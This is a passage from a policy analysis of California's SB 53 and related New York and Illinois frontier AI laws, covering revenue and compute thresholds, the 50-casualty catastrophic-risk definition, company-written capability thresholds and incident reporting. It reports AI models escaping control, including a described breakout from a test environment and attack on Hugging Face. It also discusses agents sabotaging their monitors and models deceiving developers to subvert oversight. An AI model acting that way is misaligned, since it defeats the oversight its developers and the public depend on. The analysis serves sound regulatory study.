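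New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. Morrison Foerster notes that California has no such exemption. A private university in California that takes in more than $500 million from tuition and patient fees would therefore be a large developer if it trained a frontier model.

### Companies the threshold reaches late

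The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so it lags behind fast growth. In an invented example, a company that has trained a frontier model earns $400 million in 2026. By the middle of 2027 its sales are running at $4 billion a year, or about $333 million a month, so it earns more than the whole threshold every two months.

The company is still in the lower tier throughout 2027 because its tier depends on its 2026 revenue, which was $400 million. It can release a much stronger model in July 2027 with only a basic transparency report, and it owes none of the four quarterly summaries that a large developer would normally send that year. On 1 January 2028 it becomes a large developer and needs a published framework immediately, because SB 53 provides no grace period.

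The rule also lags when revenue falls. A developer that earned $600 million in 2026 and $100 million in 2027 keeps the heavier duties through 2027 and loses them in January 2028, even if it still runs the same models.

This delay gives companies certainty. On the first day of each year a company can work out its status from closed accounts, and a growing company has months of warning before it needs a framework. SB 53 also makes predictability a factor in the state's reviews of the definitions, which must consider whether developers can tell before they begin training that they will qualify. A test based on current monthly revenue would respond sooner, but a company could move in and out of the category as sales rose and fell. The legislature could have kept the annual test and added a second one that applied as soon as revenue in the current year passed a higher figure, such as $1 billion.

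A change of ownership can affect a developer's status more quickly. If a large company buys control of a small frontier developer in June, the affiliate rule seems to make the developer large at once, because their combined revenue in the previous year was above the threshold. If a large company spins off its AI laboratory as an independent business, the laboratory may stop counting as large that day, even though its staff and models are the same.

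### Regulating companies instead of models

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for entity-based regulation, which focuses on the companies that develop frontier AI instead of individual models.

Much of SB 53 fits that idea. A framework must describe how a company protects its model weights, governs itself, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using AI internally. These are organisational practices, and most of them apply to several models. A company-level rule can also cover strong models that took little compute to train. If the duties apply to everything a qualifying company builds, officials do not need to check whether its distilled model or its efficient new flagship passed 10^26 operations.

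Under the July version of SB 53, a developer with one model above 10^26 operations counted as a large developer, and its duties extended to its foundation models generally. It could leave a model out of its safety protocol, but had to explain how it decided that the model posed no material catastrophic risk. The September amendments removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill. The final law therefore applies a company test in addition to a model test, and a large developer's framework need cover only its frontier models.

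SB 53 keeps one part of the older design in its employee protections, which define catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model, without a compute threshold. A safety employee at a frontier developer who warns the Attorney General about a dangerous model trained with 10^25 operations can have legal protection, even though the company does not have to report on that model.

Revenue may be a poor way to choose which companies to regulate. In a letter reprinted in the Assembly committee's September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations urged legislators to focus on "model risk, not developer size". They cited DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build influential and potentially risky models. They overstated how far the threshold exempts smaller frontier developers, which still have the basic duties, and elsewhere in the letter they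 asked for lighter obligations. But the California Report supports their objection to selecting companies by size, since it found general company-level thresholds "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape".

The California Report says that revenue thresholds may miss small developers with powerful models and may cover huge companies from other industries that are only exploring AI. SB 53 largely avoids the second problem, because a bank or car maker has no duties until it begins to train a frontier model, but it can still miss small developers.

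Supporters defended the threshold partly by arguing that small companies are less dangerous. In its letter supporting the bill, reprinted in the same analysis, Anthropic described exempt companies as less likely to develop powerful models. That may be true of small companies in general, but the $500 million test applies only to companies that have already trained or begun training a frontier model. At that stage, revenue is a poor indicator of what the model can do.

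The better defence is that revenue measures ability to pay. SB 53's review clause reflects this view, since it directs the state to keep the definition fitted to "well-resourced frontier developers". Revenue is also easier to measure than spending on AI research, because companies already total it for their accounts, whereas they would have to decide which salaries and chips count as research.

Ability to pay is a fairly strong reason to exempt low-revenue developers from audits and fees, but a weak reason to exempt them from the framework and the quarterly summaries. An annual independent audit is a real expense for a young company, and so is a share of New York's regulatory costs. A framework and a quarterly summary are cheaper. Bommasani and colleagues defended reporting partly because companies already produce much of the material, and a company that can pay for 10^26 operations can probably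 afford to write it up. A new laboratory may not have that material yet, so its costs would be higher than an established developer's. But the state has reason to ask about a frontier developer that has no written account of how it assesses danger.

### New York's disclosure filing

California doesn't require large developers to register, so outsiders have to infer who is covered from who publishes a framework. New York will have a list of covered developers. Section 1428 of its amended law bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the regulator's costs.

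According to the New York State Senate's text, the statement must give every name under which the company does business, its main address, its New York offices and three contacts. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did so in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the duty covers only owners of 50% or more. The company must renew the statement early if the model changes owners or the information materially changes. The regulator must publish the list of companies that have filed, without their contact details.

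The ownership data should help officials apply the affiliate rule, because control of a private company is hard to trace from outside. Journalists and researchers can use the public list to notice when a well-known developer is missing, but that developer may have trained nothing above 10^26 operations, earned less than $500 million, kept its models out of New York, or ignored the law. The statute doesn't require filers to state their revenue or training compute, and a company that considers itself below either threshold files nothing. The regulator can ask filers for more information and write rules to implement the law, so it may be able to fill in some of this missing information by requiring smaller frontier developers to identify themselves.

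The regulator may, after notice and a hearing, fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. It may also collect the costs the company owes. The fine for a full year's delay would be $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. The Attorney General could probably also seek the Act's larger civil penalties if a company fails to submit a required document.

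## The numerical definition of catastrophic risk

The compute and revenue thresholds determine which companies owe reports. Even a company above both thresholds has to plan for, assess and report to the state only the dangers that meet the statutory definition of catastrophic risk, which is based on the number of casualties and the dollar amount of damage.

### The definition, clause by clause

The definition is one long sentence in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. The outcome must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

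- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 defines exactly how bad an outcome must be, but describes the required likelihood only as "foreseeable and material," without giving a probability. Suppose a safety team estimates that its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping to kill 1,000 people and a 1 in 2 chance of helping to kill 40. The expected toll is 0.1 deaths for the first danger and 20 for the second. Only the first can count as a catastrophic risk, and only if someone judges 1 in 10,000 to be material.

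"Materially contribute" is a looser test than "cause". A terrorist who releases a pathogen is the main cause of the deaths, but a developer whose model supplied the missing steps may still have contributed materially. New York first used a stricter test, which SB 53 does not include. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented the harm.

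The threshold is "more than 50" deaths or serious injuries, so exactly 50 would not meet it. On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries count together, so 10 deaths and 41 serious injuries would be enough. Casualties and property damage count separately, so an attack that seriously injured 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold.

Summaries often misstate the threshold slightly. The September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opens by describing the test as more than 50 deaths, which leaves out serious injuries. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), a law firm's note, gave New York's earlier figure as more than 100 people, but the bill's text said 100 or more. A difference of one person matters little to a company's planning, but leaving out injuries can matter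 a lot. A chemical release that killed 5 people and seriously injured 300 would meet the statutory test but not the shortened one.

Property can be "tangible or intangible", which should include things such as patents. But a separate provision near the end of SB 53's main chapter says that a loss in the value of equity (ownership shares in a company) does not count as property damage. If an unsupervised model stole $300 million from a bank and the bank's shares then lost $4 billion in value, the damage would be $300 million. New York's amended law puts this rule in its own section, as the contents list in the New York State Senate's text shows. Illinois puts it among the penalties, at least in the engrossed version of the bill, which preceded the final text (the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

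### The exclusions

The definition has three exclusions. The first covers information that a model outputs if the same information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion follows the California Report's advice, which the committee quoted, to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines.

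The exclusion clearly applies if a model repeats a passage from a chemistry textbook, but probably not if it combines forty separate papers into a protocol and corrects the user's mistakes, because nobody had published the material in that form. The committee made the same distinction between a search engine that points to information about deadly pathogens and a model that synthesises the information and guides the user through manufacture. Developers have to use their own judgement for cases in between.

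Without the words "other than a foundation model," a company could excuse its new model because a rival's model already gave the same answers, and the rival could excuse its next model in the same way.

The second exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, such as military use of a model, but not activity of state or foreign governments. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion appears redundant, since the definition already requires a material contribution.

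### What depends on the definition

The definition limits both what a large developer's framework must address and the summaries about internal use that the company sends the state. It also narrows the ban on false statements, so a company that lied about a danger to 30 people probably wouldn't break this law, though it might break another.

Two of the four kinds of reportable incident also refer to catastrophic risk, as does one of the grounds on which an employee can claim protection for reporting a danger.

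The definition also affects which local laws survive. SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A city that regulated how these developers handle lesser harms could argue that its rule falls outside the override. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so a city there could not make this argument.

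### From "mass casualties" to 50

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the term "critical harm" and did not specify a number of victims. The term covered "mass casualties" or at least $500 million in damage, resulting from attacks on critical infrastructure or from certain crimes committed by a model with limited human oversight. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, only mass casualties counted. The term also covered other grave harms "of comparable severity".

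| Text | People | Damage | Which events count together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | A "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure; no single-incident condition |
| New York, 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No single-incident condition |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
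| SB 53, final text | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident |
| New York and Illinois, 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident |

In July 2025, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk used a figure of more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September the figure was 50. The committee's later analysis lists changes that narrowed the bill to address opposition, including a general "narrowing and refining" of definitions. The list does not mention the lower figure, which on its own widened the bill.

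The revision that halved the death threshold also narrowed the definition by removing the words "scheme, or course of conduct". A single attack that killed 70 people would fall outside the July text but inside the final law. The reverse is true of a campaign of linked attacks that killed 120 people, with no more than 50 in any one attack. Whether the final law is stricter therefore depends on how the deaths are spread across attacks.

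The list of conduct also shrank. The July version included a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, along with any serious or violent felony committed with limited human intervention. The final text covers conduct only if the model acts without meaningful supervision, and it names four crimes in place of the broader felony category.

### Testing the definition

In these invented cases the model is a frontier model and, except where stated, acts without human supervision.

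**Three attacks with 40 deaths each.** Over one week, a model breaks into the control systems of three chemical plants, and the resulting leaks kill 40 people at each. SB 53's list of covered conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks, and the total of 120 deaths is more than twice the number required. But the words "single incident" exclude the case. SB 53 does not define an incident, so a lawyer for the state could argue that one model carrying out one plan is one incident. The drafting history makes that argument harder, because legislators removed language that covered the case.

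If a model destroyed equipment and records worth $900 million at a payments company and hurt no one, the damage would fall $100 million short of SB 53's $1 billion threshold. If the company also lost $3 billion in sales while its systems were down, the result would depend on whether lost sales count as a "loss of property". The July wording, which referred to "rights in money or property", would have given the state a better argument that they do. SB 53 does not adjust the threshold for inflation, so at 3% a year the same damage would exceed it within four years.

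If a model ran a telephone scam that took $5,000 from each of 400,000 people, the total would be $2 billion, twice the dollar threshold. The definition names theft by false pretense, which includes this scam, but the words "single incident" again exclude it unless a court treats the whole scam as one incident. The word "scheme" would have covered the case almost perfectly.

A model that copies itself to a server its developer does not control can pose a catastrophic risk even if no one is hurt, because the definition covers what a model may foreseeably do as well as what it has done. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", so evading control is not enough by itself. The developer must be able to see a plausible route from the escape to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If there is such a route, the framework must address it. Whether the company must report the escape as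 an incident is a separate question.

The definition would not cover a model that ran thousands of false accounts, misled voters and changed the result of a national election. The case would not meet the outcome requirement, because there would be no casualties or property damage, or the conduct requirement, because deceiving voters is not one of the named crimes. Yet the committee discussed political harm at some length when it explained why frontier models are dangerous. It cited deepfakes in election campaigns, chatbots that persuade people better than humans do, and the fear that powerful groups will use AI to suppress dissent. The definition leaves all of these out unless they also lead to casualties or property damage on the required scale.

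If an air traffic system built on a frontier model misjudged the distance between two aircraft and 200 people died, the case would meet the definition's requirements for the number of deaths and for a single incident. It would still fall outside the list of conduct, because an accidental error is not murder or assault and the model would not have escaped anyone's control. The committee's analysis treats malfunctions as one of three main categories of risk from these models, but the definition covers a malfunction only if it involves one of the listed kinds of conduct.

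Suppose a criminal gang has a model write malicious software, checks each step, and shuts down a group of hospitals, killing eighty patients. The attack probably falls outside the definition, which requires "no meaningful human oversight", because the gang was supervising the model closely. SB 53 does not specify that the oversight must be lawful or well-intentioned. Oddly, the attack might have counted if the gang had been less careful. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's reason for the list, that frontier models let people do things that used to need an expert, which applies just as well when the model is an assistant. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and the July text of SB 53 covered assistance with any cyberattack.

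### What "single incident" leaves out

The chemical plants and the telephone scam fall outside the definition only because their harm was spread across separate incidents. This might matter on a much larger scale. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a system far more capable than people. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic instability, which weaken institutions and reinforce one another until society collapses from a shock it could once have absorbed.

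SB 53's definition fits decisive risks, which come from a single sudden event. A pandemic from an engineered pathogen or a vast autonomous cyberattack would be a single incident of a listed kind. The definition mostly excludes accumulative risks, in which years of erosion make a later shock fatal. That shock might qualify, but a framework would not have to address the erosion that preceded it.

Restoring "course of conduct" would not solve this, because the definition also applies to each developer separately. If ten companies' models each contributed slightly to a collapse of public trust in news, banks and courts, it's possible that no single company's model would have contributed materially, and then no company would have to report on it.

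Kasirzadeh makes a conceptual argument about how a catastrophe could happen and does not estimate how likely it is. The argument concerns harm far beyond 50 deaths. Even readers who doubt the scenario can accept that the standing duties in the state laws do not cover accumulative risk, so a company could file every summary on time without mentioning it.

### The European definition

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without a casualty figure or a single-incident requirement. Under Article 3, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale along the value chain, the sequence of companies that build on a model and pass products to one another. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights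 or society as a whole.

Most of the cases that fall outside California's definition could qualify here. The election case directly affects fundamental rights and society. The harms from the scam and the linked attacks can be added together, because the total does not have to come from one event. A malfunction in a widely used system could count even if no one identifies a crime. Accumulative harm also fits, at least in principle, because reach is part of what makes a risk systemic.

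Elsewhere, the AI Act uses numbers to help identify models, not to measure harm. For example, the California Report notes, in a passage the committee reprinted, that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users may count as having a high impact on the EU's internal market.

Because the definition is so broad, a provider cannot work out from it how much harm makes an impact "significant", and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a gradual loss of trust in news qualifies. The definition may even be narrower than California's in one respect. A chemical attack that killed 60 people in one building would clearly exceed California's numerical threshold, but someone could argue that harm confined to one building has not spread at scale.

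### The defence of a number

A large developer in California can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a false statement about catastrophic risk or for failing to follow its own framework, so it should be able to tell which dangers the duties cover. Under SB 1047, which used the phrase "mass casualties", a developer would have had to guess whether 15 deaths were enough, and the phrase "comparable severity" would have made this harder. SB 53 reduces the uncertainty by setting the casualty threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but it leaves "material", "serious injury" and "incident" undefined.

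The numerical threshold also limits the duties to extreme harm. Fraud, product defects and ordinary crimes already have their own laws, and SB 53 provides that its duties add to existing ones without replacing them. If every harm counted, officials would have to look for pandemic warnings among reports of billing errors. The law needs some limit on adding harms together for the same reason. Over several years, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have some connection to more than 50 deaths, so a law that added them all up would treat every popular model as a catastrophic risk.

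The choice of 50 over 40 or 60 also matters less than it seems when a company assesses risks in advance, because no one can forecast a death toll to the nearest ten. A developer that finds its model could help someone kill 40 people with a nerve agent will usually have to accept that the same attack would kill 60 in a more crowded room. Dangers whose maximum toll falls just below the threshold are probably rare. The exact figure matters more after an event, when investigators can count the victims.

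None of this does much to justify the words "single incident". The July phrase, "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", would also have given fair notice and limited the duties to extreme harm, because the total still had to pass the same threshold. It would have covered the chemical plants and the scam but not unrelated deaths among a chatbot's users. In its list of changes, the committee gave only the general reason of answering opponents.

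Legislators can also keep the number for catastrophes and write a separate test for other harms. An Illinois bill separate from SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion for catastrophic risk but adds a "child safety risk" with no minimum number of victims. The child safety test covers chatbots that have at least a million monthly users and that minors are likely to use. A provider would have to report the death or injury of a single child within 15 days if it resulted from chatbot behavior that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing the harm if a human did it.

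## Thresholds that developers write for themselves

SB 53 lets each large developer decide how capable a model must be before it needs further safeguards. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the developer's framework must describe the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. These thresholds usually describe something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon.

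The company must also "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it does not. The state therefore enforces commitments that the company chose. The framework itself is a standing duty, but most of the safeguards promised in it apply only once the company finds, through its own tests, that a model has crossed a threshold the company set.

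Suppose two companies each build a model that can plan a chemical attack. One had promised to stop work on any such model until it had better safeguards, and the other had promised to "consider further measures". If both continue their work unchanged, only the first has broken the law.

Legislators adopted developers' existing practice of setting their own thresholds. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in the published policies of nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

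### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or engineers a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
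| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

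A model that reaches High in any area needs strong security controls. If it reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. If it reaches High in cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misalignment (acting against its developers' intentions) when OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. If a model reaches Critical in any area, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

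Test scores do not determine these decisions on their own. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model called Astra. It then began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, and paused many training and testing jobs until it could move them to more secure systems. Other Astra work continued under the stricter controls, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI estimates there that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical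 model in cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model to selected organisations two days later.

Crossing the highest threshold changed how OpenAI worked on Astra but did not keep the model off the market. OpenAI's promise to halt lasts only until it has specified safeguards that it judges adequate.

Anthropic makes similar judgements about its own thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel weapons of this kind.

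### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

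The disagreement is about the table row for High cybersecurity capability. The column of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But according to the risk column, a model able to get past OpenAI's monitoring could be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

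OpenAI reads the two columns together. It argues that the safeguards address that particular risk, so they apply only to a model with both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI calls the existing wording "ambiguous" and promises to clarify the intended meaning in later versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, and that the company could not prove the model lacked autonomy.

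The critics' reading seems better. Elsewhere in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI lists claims it might rely on to show that it is protected against a misaligned model, and one is that the model cannot act autonomously. This suggests that OpenAI had to demonstrate a lack of autonomy as part of its safeguards, and that a lack of autonomy did not excuse it from having safeguards.

Demonstrating it would have been hard. OpenAI admits in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also admits that its monitoring of internal use did not run in real time, and so would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report. The card's evidence on the model's autonomy is mixed. US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work, but it solved none of the challenges in an outside firm's test of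 multi-stage attacks.

If the critics are right, OpenAI may have broken SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. It might also have made a misleading statement about its compliance, since the system card's introduction describes the safeguards associated with High capability as activated. SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and an ambiguous rule would help OpenAI use that excuse. The excuse doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework, although a court would still have to decide what the framework required.

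The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were, according to Nolan (2026) in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*. Nolan mentions no ruling or penalty over the February complaint.

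Several experts also told Nolan that the July attack appeared to meet the Critical definition. OpenAI did not answer her questions about this. Johnston thought the definition, read plainly, covered the models, but he conceded that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because OpenAI could say the models had not found the most serious kinds of flaw.

### Separate documents for the law

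By then California may no longer have been able to enforce the Preparedness Framework. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as its frontier AI framework under SB 53. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that exceed legal requirements.

The new document has three tiers of cyber capability, and the top two repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word. The Preparedness Framework lists required safeguards for each level, but the new document gives descriptions and examples of its tiers and a general rule instead. Under that rule, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" unless it adds measures that reduce the risk sufficiently. To prove a breach, the state would probably have to show that OpenAI misjudged what was acceptable, which is much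 harder than showing that it skipped a listed safeguard. A state lawyer might answer that both documents should bind OpenAI because, in its own words, they "together describe OpenAI's practices".

The choice of document also affects which models the promises cover. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds and can cover a distilled model whose capabilities have risen unexpectedly. The Frontier Governance Framework covers frontier models as SB 53 defines them and models that the EU treats as posing systemic risk, so a small but capable model may fall outside it.

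The reused definitions also set a far higher threshold for harm than SB 53 does. OpenAI wrote the High and Critical levels to detect "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that could help someone kill 200 people might therefore pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53 without reaching High.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project and is critical of the arrangement, says the legal document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

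There is a reasonable case for keeping two documents. If breaking any voluntary promise carried a $1 million penalty, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise less. Separate documents let a company publish ambitious plans and revise them as it learns, but the legal duty may then apply to the weaker one.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

The summaries that large developers send the state every three months must cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has opened an online portal for these summaries and for incident reports, as described on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

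The word "any" matters because SB 53 doesn't state how often a company must carry out an assessment or what it must test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the general problem. If a reporting duty applies only when a company has assessed a risk, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, the company has an incentive to skip it or do it less rigorously.

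If a company tests whether its internal coding agents would sabotage their monitors and finds that they sometimes do, it has to summarise that finding for the state. A rival that ran no such tests has nothing alarming to summarise, even if its agents are worse. The summary is due on a schedule, but its content depends on testing that the company can choose not to do.

SB 53 limits this incentive but doesn't remove it. A framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and how it reviews its assessments before using a model extensively inside the company. Skipping tests is a violation if the framework promises them monthly, but may not be if it promises them "where appropriate". OpenAI's legal framework applies to internally deployed models only "in some cases", in connection with the risk that a model circumvents oversight. SB 53 names that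 risk as one example of the internal dangers a framework must address, so the statute seems to require broader coverage.

The state can also do little with the summaries it receives. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the provision does not mention internal-use summaries. The yearly public report on incidents doesn't cover them either. Arnold and Llerena find these limits confusing because assessments of unreleased models are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security. They recommend minimum requirements for assessments and would let companies combine and anonymise reports, so that companies aren't harmed by assessing their models carefully.

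### Changing a framework

SB 53 allows a large developer to change its framework without anyone's approval, even if the change weakens the safeguards. The developer has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so it could remove a promise to pause development, release the model the next day and publish its reasons four weeks later.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy shows how strong the pressure to make such changes can be. The original policy committed the company to add specified safeguards when a model reached a given capability, or else to pause. Version 3.0 dropped the core commitment to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original, said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because admitting they had them could force a very costly slowdown while competitors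 kept building. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

His explanation identifies a weakness in any threshold that a company both writes and applies. The more the company must do once its model crosses the threshold, the more it gains by finding that the model falls short. Weakening those requirements removes the temptation to misjudge the model, but it also removes the safeguard.

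SB 53 may not have applied to this revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic's framework under SB 53 was the Frontier Compliance Framework, the law's rule on publishing a justification applied only to that document.

Some frameworks let a developer weaken its safeguards without revising the framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions are serious, but the safeguards required at a threshold still depend partly on what the least careful company does.

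### The case for leaving thresholds to developers

Capability thresholds are based directly on what a model can do, unlike the statutory thresholds for compute and revenue. But a legislature would struggle to write good capability thresholds. Dean Ball has said that SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher thinks Ball is probably right that policymakers should not write the technical standards.

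Companies can also act faster than legislatures. SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature. OpenAI extended its monitoring of Astra within eleven days of deciding that it could not rule out Critical capability. Google DeepMind (2025) has since added a class of "Tracked Capability Levels" to its framework, in force from 17 April 2026.

The speed argument is a strong reason to let a company add or tighten thresholds, but a weaker reason to let it relax one just as a model approaches it. Legislators could, for example, let stricter rules take effect at once but require notice before a weaker rule applies.

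Developers' expertise also doesn't settle who should interpret the thresholds they write. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, by Gallagher's account, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and explained that the threshold did not apply to a model built for coding. Outsiders could see the gap because xAI had published a number. They had much less to go on in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI had written the rule, chosen the tests and explained afterwards what the rule meant.

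Gallagher would instead have someone other than the developers write the standards. In American financial reporting, an expert non-profit body writes the accounting rules under a federal agency's oversight, so companies do not draft the rules that auditors check them against. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit, but an auditor who checks a vague framework may find little. An independent body could keep much of the technical knowledge that Ball values if it attracted people who understand the models and revised its standards quickly enough.

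## What counts as a critical safety incident

Incident reports cover events that have already happened, whereas frontier AI frameworks and quarterly summaries mostly cover harm that could happen. A developer therefore can't avoid writing an incident report by declining to run a test, but it may not notice an incident if it monitors its models badly.

CounselStack's copy of SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, each limited by a condition. New York and Illinois define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena.

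| Kind | Event | Narrowing condition |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft or tampering | "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights (exfiltration means copying them out) | It "results in death or bodily injury" |
| Catastrophic harm | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | The harm has already occurred |
| Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model" | It causes "death or bodily injury" |
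| Deception of the developer | A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" on its own developer in order to "subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place | It happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the way it happens "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |

### Harm as a condition

Weight theft or loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it injures even one person, however minor the injury. Property damage of any size doesn't count. For example, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks step by step with software tools, might escape its developer's control and delete a pharmacy's records. If one patient gets the wrong dose as a result and collapses, the developer must report the incident. If the agent instead destroyed the records of 300 companies, costing $800 million but injuring no one, the developer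 wouldn't have to report it as a loss of control. It wouldn't count as catastrophic harm either, because the damage is below $1 billion.

Stolen weights rarely hurt anyone on the day of the theft. If a foreign intelligence service copies a frontier model in March and uses it in October to attack a hospital, and a patient dies, California does not require the developer to report the theft during those seven months. After the death, the developer must report only if it learns that its stolen model contributed. The report would have been most useful in March, when the state could have warned hospitals. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report weight theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt.

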